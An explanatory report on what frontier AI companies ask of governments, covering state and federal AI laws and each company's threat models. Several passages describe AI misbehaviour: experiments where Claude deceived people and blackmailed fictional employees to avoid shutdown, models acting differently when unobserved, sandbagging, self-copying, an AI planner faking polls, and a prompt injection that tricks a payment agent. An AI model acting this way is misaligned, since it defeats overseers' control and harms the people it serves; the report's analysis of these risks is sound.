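# What frontier AI companies ask of governments, and the dangers they say justify it

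## The companies, the basic terms and the laws in dispute

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. They have warned in essays and safety policies that such systems could help someone kill large numbers of people, or could escape human control. They also lobby governments about the laws that would bind them. Since 2023, the industry's requests have ranged from an international inspection agency to a halt on state AI laws. Observers disagree about how far the stated dangers, rather than commercial interest, explain those requests.

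AI companies sometimes warn of their technology's dangers in the same documents they use to attract investors. In a leaked prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

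### What the companies sell

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and earns money from subscriptions, advertising shown to some non-paying users, and businesses that build its models into their own software. Because it has so many ordinary users, it has a direct stake in laws on privacy, children and consumer harm as well as laws on catastrophic risks. In late September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

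Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. It sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and programmers, who pay largely by usage, so rules on consumer products affect a smaller share of its business than of OpenAI's. Its reputation for caution is arguably part of what it sells.

Google earns most of its income from advertising. It also rents out computing power, designs its own AI chips and puts its Gemini models into its search engine, phones and office software. Google DeepMind, its research laboratory under Demis Hassabis, develops those models and publishes much of the company's work on AI risk. The company's lobbyists work in a different part of the business. Google also owns a minority stake in Anthropic, a rival.

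xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has changed hands in a way that matters for reading its positions. In March 2025 it bought X, Musk's social network, in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion. Tesla, Musk's car company, later put in $2 billion, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over the whole, as Fortune (2026) reported. The parties released little about the structure. TaxProf Blog (2026), working from Musk's statements and press reports, describes a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion and left it in existence as a SpaceX subsidiary. SpaceX has since become a public company, so xAI now answers to a parent with outside shareholders, government contracts and a satellite business.

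Its finances have changed just as much. At the time of the merger, xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, and spent $16.4 billion on capital equipment, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Grok accounts for only part of that revenue. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, also lists leases of computing capacity, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Musk's group therefore apparently earns money from the growth of two frontier developers it competes with.

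All four companies both lobby the US government and sell to it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave each of them a contract worth up to $200 million.

Three more companies are useful for comparison. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and for years let anyone download its Llama models, so it had particular reason to worry about laws that hold a developer responsible for what others do with a model. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and owns a large share of OpenAI. Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry runs on, and it loses sales directly when the US government tightens export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips abroad.

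### Threat models and policy positions

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and how bad the harm would be. A policy position is what a company asks a government to do or not do, in public, in a formal filing or in private. A company can hold a frightening threat model and a mild policy position without contradiction if it believes stronger rules would not work. It can also hold a strong position that its threat model does not support.

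Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. For example, a person with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot for help in making a pathogen, and thousands could die because the developer had dropped some of its safeguards to keep up with a competitor. One proposed remedy is a law that makes developers publish how they test for this danger and what they do about it. Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law, arguing that once these practices are law, companies cannot quietly abandon them as competition intensifies.

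Requiring a company to publish its safety plan helps stop the person with the pathogen only if a regulator, a customer or an employee reads the plan, sees that it is poor or that the company has broken it, and can make the company change course. Someone could therefore accept the scenario and still think the rule too weak.

Besides misuse, the feared dangers include misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended, for instance by concealing what it is doing from the people testing it. In the worst cases this leads to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down the system. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could bring on any of these dangers faster than governments can react. In the blueprint it published in June 2026, OpenAI named cyberattacks, weapons of mass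 destruction, recursive self-improvement and loss of control as the main concerns of a federal law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through that blueprint clause by clause and pointed out that such a list omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms behind most existing AI regulation. She found the narrow focus defensible, since the listed risks are the catastrophic ones, and also convenient for a company with products to sell.

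### How a company takes a position

Companies make their requests most visibly in essays and blueprints, which reach journalists and legislators and let a company explain its reasoning at length while committing it to very little. Such proposals also raise the fear of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Khan worries that OpenAI's blueprint would leave a regulator free to revise its own standards, and therefore open to influence from whichever party knows the technology best.

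Registered positions on bills and comments to agencies are more exact. In California's legislature, companies can go on record as supporting a bill, opposing it, or taking a conditional stance between the two. Google's position on SB 1047 was "Oppose Unless Amended". When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each submitted written recommendations, which are public.

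Private lobbying is less well documented. US law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not what their lobbyists asked for. Outsiders often have to infer influence from the result. An early version of the White House's June 2026 order on AI gave the government 90 days to review a new model under a voluntary scheme, but the signed version gave it 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as "the AI industry's latest victury". This is good evidence of what the industry wanted, but weak evidence of what any one company said in private meetings.

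Trade associations lobby on behalf of many firms, so a member can benefit from their opposition to a bill without signing its own name. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon among others, opposed New York's frontier AI bill in 2025. Election spending is even further removed from a company's official position. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has used what is legally his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it.

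A company's positions can differ between these channels for innocent reasons. A trade association must take a position all its members can accept, so the most reluctant member often determines it. Particle News reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audit bill while trade groups attacked it. Companies also change their minds when legislators amend a bill. An apparent contradiction may also be a bargain. OpenAI's blueprint praised the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, then asked Congress to copy them into federal law and override the originals. Overriding state laws with a federal law on the same matter is called preemption. OpenAI can sincerely like the content of a state law and still want Congress, rather than the states, to set the rules.

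Another, less innocent reason is that a company can win public trust with an essay and use a private meeting to remove a clause that would have cost it money. When its public and private positions conflict, the request that could have changed the text of a law is usually the better guide to what the company wanted.

### The laws in dispute

| Date | Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
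|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Required developers of the largest models to share information with the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable | In force; the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
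| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Would have required precautions against catastrophe, a shutdown capability and yearly audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| May to December 2025 | Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, for ten years in the first version | Failed twice in Congress |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Offers a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, in three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three; xAI signed only safety and security; Meta refused |
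| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Directs federal agencies to sue states or withhold funds | State laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Follows SB 53 closely, with faster incident reports | Amended text of March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
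| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Sets up voluntary government access to powerful models before release | In force; rules out compulsory licensing |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Adds a yearly independent audit to the California model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive order on terminology | Replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage | In force |

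SB 1047 defined the main points of dispute. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Their developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. They would also have had to assess each model before using or releasing it, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages or an injunction. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic offered guarded support. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

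California's next attempt, SB 53, requires much less. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to show that it took reasonable care. The state can impose a penalty of up to $1 million on a developer that doesn't comply. That sum is trivial for companies valued at more than a trillion dollars, so the pressure to comply has to come mostly from publicity and from employees who report violations. Much of what the framework must contain was already common practice. Anthropic says its compliance framework grew largely out of practices it had followed for years, and it keeps a separate voluntary policy for commitments beyond the law.

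New York and Illinois built on this. The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so xAI qualifies through SpaceX even if Grok earns little. New York's original text also had a $100 million test for training costs, but the final version uses California's definitions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

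The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A slow rise in unemployment would not count, however large. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The first of these is misuse, and the last is close to what the companies call loss of control.

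The states differ most in how they check on developers. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement revived from SB 1047. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because the model looks dangerous.

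The three states' laws have effects well beyond their borders, because developers seldom build a separate model for each state. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the result of these laws a de facto national standard.

The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with catastrophic risk, and it is the only one xAI accepted. Meta rejected the code, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Act allows fines on model developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, the maximum would be billions of dollars.

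In Washington, the main effort in 2025 was to remove state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on such rules from the budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, despite pressure from the White House and the technology industry (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). President Trump then issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and proposing a light federal framework in their place. A leaked draft criticised SB 53, but the final text named only Colorado's law, which deals with discrimination (DLA Piper, 2025). Such an order directs federal agencies but cannot cancel a state statute. That normally takes Congress or valid agency action, according to JD Supra. Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would set national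 rules.

The order of June 2026 came from a different worry, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, which had alarmed intelligence and security officials, according to NOTUS. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All four companies already had voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft followed.

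On 29 September 2026, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence". An order issued that day made this the federal government's name for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

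## Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk, and where each company's scenarios fall

State laws and company safety policies mostly list dangers by subject, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A legislator can't tell from such a list which remedy would work, because dangers under the same subject can have very different causes. A blackout might start with a criminal who paid for access to a model and used it to attack the grid, a model that had escaped its operators' control, or a utility's AI agent that overloaded a line without data showing it was faulty. Stricter customer vetting would prevent only the first of these.

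Shah, Irpan and colleagues (April 2025) instead sorted dangers by who or what is responsible. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is Google DeepMind's technical plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to "significantly harm humanity". This includes human extinction but not a self-driving car crash, and they leave it to society to draw the line between the two.

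For lesser dangers, they would rather release a technology in stages and fix problems as they appear. They warn that premature regulation can backfire, and cite airline deregulation as a case where looser rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. But this approach doesn't work if the first incident might be a catastrophe. Precautions against severe harm have to come before there is good evidence about it, so some will probably prove useless or do damage.

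### Who intends the harm

In misuse, the adversary is the user. The standard example is a hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help such people by giving them expertise and a large workforce, helping them avoid detection, and removing their need for human accomplices. The defence is to keep dangerous capabilities away from them by training models to refuse, monitoring use, restricting some models to vetted customers, and preventing theft of the model.

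In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, and it causes the harm knowingly. Google DeepMind uses "knowingly" very broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for its output if that reason lies somewhere in the model or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A loan model that marks down applicants from minority groups is therefore misaligned, and so is a chatbot that flatters its users. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral, with no way of knowing about the funeral, has only made a mistake.

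The form of misalignment that most worries Google DeepMind's researchers is deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers do not want and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. They describe three steps that could lead to this. First, training accidentally rewards some bad behaviour, which happens often. The system then learns a lasting goal from those rewards, and finally becomes good enough at planning to pursue the goal and hide it. The researchers think the planning ability is very likely to arrive, but rate the lasting goal anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", and had not seen it happen as of April 2025. Some of the gravest warnings about AI therefore depend on a step whose likelihood these researchers were very unsure about.

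Mistakes involve no adversary. The system causes harm directly, through a short series of actions, without knowing that it will. The paper's example is the overloaded power line.

Structural risks build up slowly through the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, or one system's goals or safeguards, would not have prevented the harm. Examples include the gradual transfer of political decisions to AI and a dictatorship that AI surveillance makes permanent.

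The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, already makes catastrophic human error rare and should work on AI error too. It admits two exceptions. An AI system doing original research might accidentally create something deadly, and armed forces might deploy unreliable systems because they fear falling behind. All four companies took Pentagon contracts in 2025, so the military exception deserves more attention than the paper gives it.

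Google DeepMind leaves out structural risks for a different reason. Each one needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which a developer can't supply alone. This is a judgement about what engineers can do, not about how bad the harm would be, and the company calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. By the same reasoning, the dangers a developer can't fix are the ones that most need government action. A company that bases its policy requests on its engineers' list of dangers will tend to miss them.

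### What the plan takes for granted

Shah and colleagues rely on five assumptions. Developers will keep using today's methods, which combine large amounts of computing power and data with learning and search. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, though 2030 is plausible. Recursive self-improvement could set off a runaway feedback loop. Progress will be roughly continuous, without huge sudden jumps in ability.

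Google DeepMind relies heavily on the last assumption, which lets it postpone dealing with the most speculative dangers and count on seeing them coming. But it means continuity relative to computing power and research effort, and says explicitly that it does not assume any limit on progress per year. If AI does most of the research, the effort going into AI could multiply within months. Engineers might still see every step, because each new system would be only somewhat better than the last, but a legislature might not keep up. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, and the audits do not start until 2028.

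Google DeepMind proposes responding to acceleration by using AI for safety research too, so that safety research keeps pace. It concedes that it can't predict whether automation will help safety work as much as it helps make models more capable. No comparable remedy exists for lawmaking, so anyone who takes the feedback loop seriously has a reason to want some legal powers in place before the evidence for using them is complete.

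### Cases that cross the boundaries

Shah and colleagues warn that their four kinds of risk overlap and do not cover every case. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself to computers outside the company. Some more ordinary cases are harder to classify.

Suppose a business lets an AI agent read its email and make payments, and a thief emails it hidden instructions to transfer money. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Because the user is the victim, this isn't misuse under the paper's strict definition, but it is under the looser one, which covers any human deliberately turning the system to harm. If the agent had no way to detect the trick, it has also made a mistake. If the model picked up signs of fraud and paid anyway, it might also count as misaligned, because the paper defines knowledge broadly. In its current safety framework, xAI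 (2026) treats such hijacking as part of malicious use. That is reasonable, but the usual remedy for misuse fails because the thief has no account to suspend. Security standards for agents, or liability for whoever deployed one carelessly, would help more.

The definitions leave a larger gap when a faction uses AI to seize power. If its members are customers breaking the developer's rules, this is misuse. If they run the company, or the government that controls it, the system is doing what its developer intends, so the case is neither misuse nor misalignment. It is not clearly structural either, since stopping a few people would prevent it. The definitions assume that the developer has good intentions, which is natural in a company's engineering plan, but legislators have no reason to assume this.

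Suppose every company skips its safety tests to keep up with the others, and one of the untested models helps a terrorist carry out an attack. The attack is misuse, because that company's own safeguards could have prevented it. But with every company cutting corners, another model would probably have led to a similar disaster, so the high probability of some attack is a structural risk. Punishing the company whose model happened to be used would address the misuse but might do little to reduce the structural risk.

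Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's operating policy, contains a small version of this problem. When Google DeepMind judges whether it may release a dangerous model, it can consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, because its own release would then add little risk. Each such judgement may be correct, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the difficulty, warning that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

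The gradual handover of decisions to machines is the clearest case of structural risk. A bank lets AI approve loans, a ministry lets it draft rules, voters ask it whom to support, and eventually nobody can take these decisions back without serious disruption. No one intends this outcome, and no system misbehaves. Shah and colleagues call this passive loss of control. They distinguish it from two active forms, in which either a person deliberately releases an AI, which they would treat as misuse, or a misaligned system escapes by itself. The classification changes if the AI encourages the handover. In one of their examples, an AI city planner invents polls and hides complaints to get its plan adopted, which counts as misalignment.

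"Loss of control" can therefore refer to a crime, a technical failure or a slow social change. When a company asks for a law against it, the kind of law needed depends on which of these the company means. The Illinois definition of catastrophe, for example, requires a single incident, so it would never apply to a slow social change.

### The dangers each company lists

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the widest set of dangers. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers five. The first is misalignment, which he calls autonomy risks. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but reports that in experiments Claude has deceived people and blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Rivals' models often did the same. Critics say such experiments push a model into bad behaviour. Amodei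 answers that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that one of the experiments used Anthropic's actual training environments.

His second danger is mass killing by individuals or small groups, above all with biological weapons. He argues that people with the skill to release a plague usually have a career, a stable temperament and little wish to do it, but that AI could give that skill to people who do want to. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. Amodei thinks the best objection is that perhaps very few people would try, because an attack would take months of patient work and might infect the attacker. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but that the risk is serious over several years and millions of people.

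The third danger is the use of AI to seize or keep power, which he thinks probably deserves substantially more worry than attacks by small groups. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might do this, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. The fourth danger is economic. AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and concentrate wealth so much that ordinary citizens lose their political leverage. The fifth is indirect effects, such as unhealthy dependence on AI and a loss of purpose. The fourth and fifth dangers are largely structural.

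An essay like Amodei's binds nobody, so it can list many dangers. A safety framework commits a company to test for each danger it names and to act on the results, so the company has a reason to keep the list short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such frameworks, including Anthropic, whose framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The length of Amodei's list is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

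OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Fortune (2025) described the last as the possibility that models "will self-improve and escape human control". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a second tier of dangers to study, including models that deliberately underperform in tests, copy themselves or undermine safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

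Google DeepMind's current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, sets capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of AI research and misalignment. xAI's June 2026 framework covers the first three and loss of control.

The table sorts the dangers in Amodei's essay and in the other three companies' frameworks. Self-improvement has its own row because it could make any of the four kinds of risk worse.

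| Kind of risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Biological attacks, cyberattacks, seizure of power by governments or companies | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| Misalignment | AI systems that deceive people or turn on them | Loss of control; under study, models that underperform on purpose, copy themselves or undermine safeguards | Models stealthy enough to undermine human control | Loss of control, including a tendency to deceive |
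| Mistakes | No category | No category | No category | No category |
| Structural risk | Job losses, concentrated wealth, unhealthy dependence on AI | No category | Mentioned only as something that automated AI research could worsen | No category |
| Self-improvement | A runaway lead for one country | AI that improves itself | AI that speeds up or automates AI research | No category |

The three frameworks agree so closely on misuse partly because of European law. In its August *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) named only malicious use and loss of control, and its December version kept to those two. Six months later, xAI listed four categories and credited the EU's Code of Practice in footnotes. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, then included harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators a year later. These lists therefore reflect regulation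 as well as what each company fears. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists similar risks, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

The companies differ more on misalignment. xAI calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", which is much more measured than Musk's public warnings of extinction. It points out that many of these scenarios assume a model good at hacking, which it already tests for, and it also measures how prone its models are to deceive. OpenAI used similar logic in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, reported that only cyber capability triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the most dangerous level of any capability. Hacking skill is a sensible warning sign for a model that might break out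 of a company's computers, but a poor one for a model that quietly sabotages the research it was asked to do. Google DeepMind tests for the danger more directly, by looking for a model that understands its own situation and can get round basic oversight. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, found that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

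None of the four columns has a category for mistakes, including the accidents in research and war that Shah and colleagues thought could be severe. None has a category for the race between companies either. Amodei discusses the race at length as an obstacle to safety but does not count it among his five dangers. Only Amodei names AI companies as possible wrongdoers. Google DeepMind considers misuse by insiders and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. That may be true for employees, but these measures would not restrain the people who set the access rules.

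Systems far beyond human ability also get little attention, though OpenAI's 2023 call for an international agency was based on the prospect of them. Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence to later research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei plays down the central danger by calling it "autonomy risks". He also objected that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability, as if progress would mostly stop at the level of a human genius. The objection is fair to both Amodei's essay and the Google DeepMind paper, but Google DeepMind's researchers at least give a reason for the limit. They say nobody yet knows what abilities such a system would have.

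### Which laws fit which danger

To counter misuse, a government would limit access to dangerous capabilities and test models for them. A developer can do much of this voluntarily, but an attacker will look for the least protected model, so the rules have to cover every developer whose models are capable enough to be dangerous. Amodei describes the temptation to drop protections as a prisoner's dilemma. The filters that block answers about biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Claude models, and any company could save that money by removing them. Access limits also work badly once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because users can often remove the safeguards with further training.

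Some of the best measures against misuse do not regulate AI. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports mandatory screening of DNA orders, which US federal law did not require when he wrote. Screening would help even against an attacker who used no AI, or used a model beyond the reach of American law.

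Vetting customers doesn't protect against a misaligned model, which may be dangerous before it has any customers. Shah and colleagues suggest treating such a model like an untrusted employee, with limited permissions and constant monitoring. A law addressing this risk would cover models that a company uses internally, require incident reports, and let outside testers examine a model early enough for their findings to matter. The voluntary access in the June 2026 executive order would only partly meet this need, because it comes shortly before release, when a company may already have relied on the model for its own research.

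Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not. He wants governments to begin with disclosure laws and add stricter ones as clearer evidence of danger emerges. But if a misaligned model can hide its behaviour from testers, the evidence for stricter laws may not appear until after the harm. Better methods for examining a model's internal workings could ease this problem, and Amodei puts considerable hope in them.

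Liability works better for mistakes than for the other three kinds of risk. When an AI agent damages a power grid by accident, a court can often trace the harm to the company that built or deployed it, so that company has a financial reason to test properly. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because no company could pay the damages for a million deaths. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses, and note that the leaders of the United States and China have both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

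Structural risks call for rules that bind all competitors. Within one country, that could mean a common safety standard, so that no company loses business by testing carefully, or taxes that spread the gains from automation. Amodei supports progressive taxation, perhaps aimed specifically at AI companies, which would cost his own company money. He also wants stronger civil-liberties law against AI surveillance by democratic governments, possibly including a constitutional amendment.

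Amodei doubts that most kinds of international cooperation on AI will work, though he thinks biological weapons may be an exception. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian states would carry on. He would instead deny them advanced chips and let democracies use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Export controls can create that lead, but companies in democratic countries could still use the extra time to race each other. He relies on a common legal framework to make them use it for safety.

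## How to tell whether a danger or a commercial interest explains a position

Amodei fears that dictatorships will use AI to seize or keep power, so he wants democracies to deny them advanced chips. People who argue about a position like this often confuse three claims: that it follows from the danger the company describes, that the company holds it because of that danger, and that it is good policy. Whether export controls follow from Amodei's fear depends on facts such as how easily China could make or smuggle the chips, which anyone can examine without knowing his motives. Whether Anthropic supports the controls because of that fear is a question about the company's motives, and it also competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips. Whether the controls are good policy depends on all their effects, including the cost to chipmakers and China's reaction.

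A position that serves a company's interests can still be right. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring one in every bedroom, and the law may save lives anyway. A sincere company can also ask for a law that does no good.

Motives still matter in practice because legislators depend on the companies for facts they can't check, such as what an unreleased model can do or what an audit would cost, and they need to know how far to discount what they hear. Knowing a company's motives also helps predict whether it will keep supporting a rule once the rule becomes expensive.

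Saying that a company holds a position because of a danger means that it would have taken a different position if it had not feared that danger. Often either the fear or the commercial interest alone would have been enough to lead the company to the same position. In that case, an outsider can infer almost nothing from the position about which one motivated the company.

### Six commercial motives

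"Self-interest" is too vague to test, because a critic can find selfish reasons both to support and to oppose almost any bill. The table separates six motives and gives the position an observer would have expected from each on SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Motive | How the company gains | Expected position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Burdening rivals | Fixed costs, such as audits, take a larger share of a small competitor's income | Support from the largest developers |
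| Avoiding liability | Fewer lawsuits and smaller damages | Opposition, and a demand that whoever misuses the model should pay |
| One set of rules instead of fifty | Lower legal costs, and no need to satisfy the strictest state | Opposition to any state law, whatever its content, and a call for federal rules |
| Government contracts | Goodwill from the officials who buy AI | Deference to Washington, and exemptions for military use |
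| Reputation | Trust from customers, and from researchers who care about safety | Public support from a company known for caution, if the bill costs it little |
| Freedom to release | No delays, and no official who can object | Opposition to duties that apply before release, strongest from a company that gives its models away |

These motives can conflict within one company. A law that requires a yearly audit imposes a trivial expense on Google and a serious one on a start-up, but it may also give a court grounds to hold Google responsible for a disaster. Explaining a position by commercial interest therefore requires saying which interest, and why it outweighed the others.

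### Five tests

The most familiar test is whether the position would leave the company worse off. A company that backs a tax on itself gives better evidence of sincerity than one that backs a research grant it hopes to win. But the test works only if the company expects to bear the loss. A company loses nothing by supporting a bill that is certain to fail, and a law that copies its existing practice may cost it very little to follow while costing a competitor a great deal.

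A sincere position should also fit the stated danger in detail. An analyst can identify which step of the threat model the proposal would interrupt, then look for mismatches, such as exemptions the danger doesn't justify or obvious precautions the company left out.

Changes of government offer another check, because an election does not change how deadly a pathogen is. If a company changes its account of the danger or its preferred remedy when a new party takes power, without new evidence about AI, it is probably trying to please the new officials. But a company that sincerely fears the danger may still accept a weak law once a strong one has become impossible, so what a company says it wants is better evidence than what it accepts.

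A sincere company should also make the same request in a closed meeting as in an essay, though outsiders can seldom check.

One can compare companies that describe the same danger but make their money differently. If they ask for the same law, the danger probably explains the request. If their requests differ in ways that match their businesses, commercial interest is probably the explanation. The comparison is imperfect because people who fear the same danger can honestly disagree about the remedy.

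### How much a position reveals

The tests help an observer estimate how much more likely a company would be to take a position if it were acting from fear than if it were acting from self-interest, but they rarely give a definite answer.

Suppose a company calls for more public research on AI safety. Suppose also that a company moved by sincere fear would do this 80% of the time and one moved by self-interest 70% of the time (these numbers are invented). An observer who had put the chance of sincerity at 50% should now raise it only to 53%, because a self-interested company would be almost as likely to make the same call.

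Now suppose the company asks for a law that would make it pay for harm others do with its models. A sincere company might do that 60% of the time and a self-interested one 10%. The same observer should move from 50% to 86%. The rule is to multiply the odds before the evidence by the ratio of the two probabilities:

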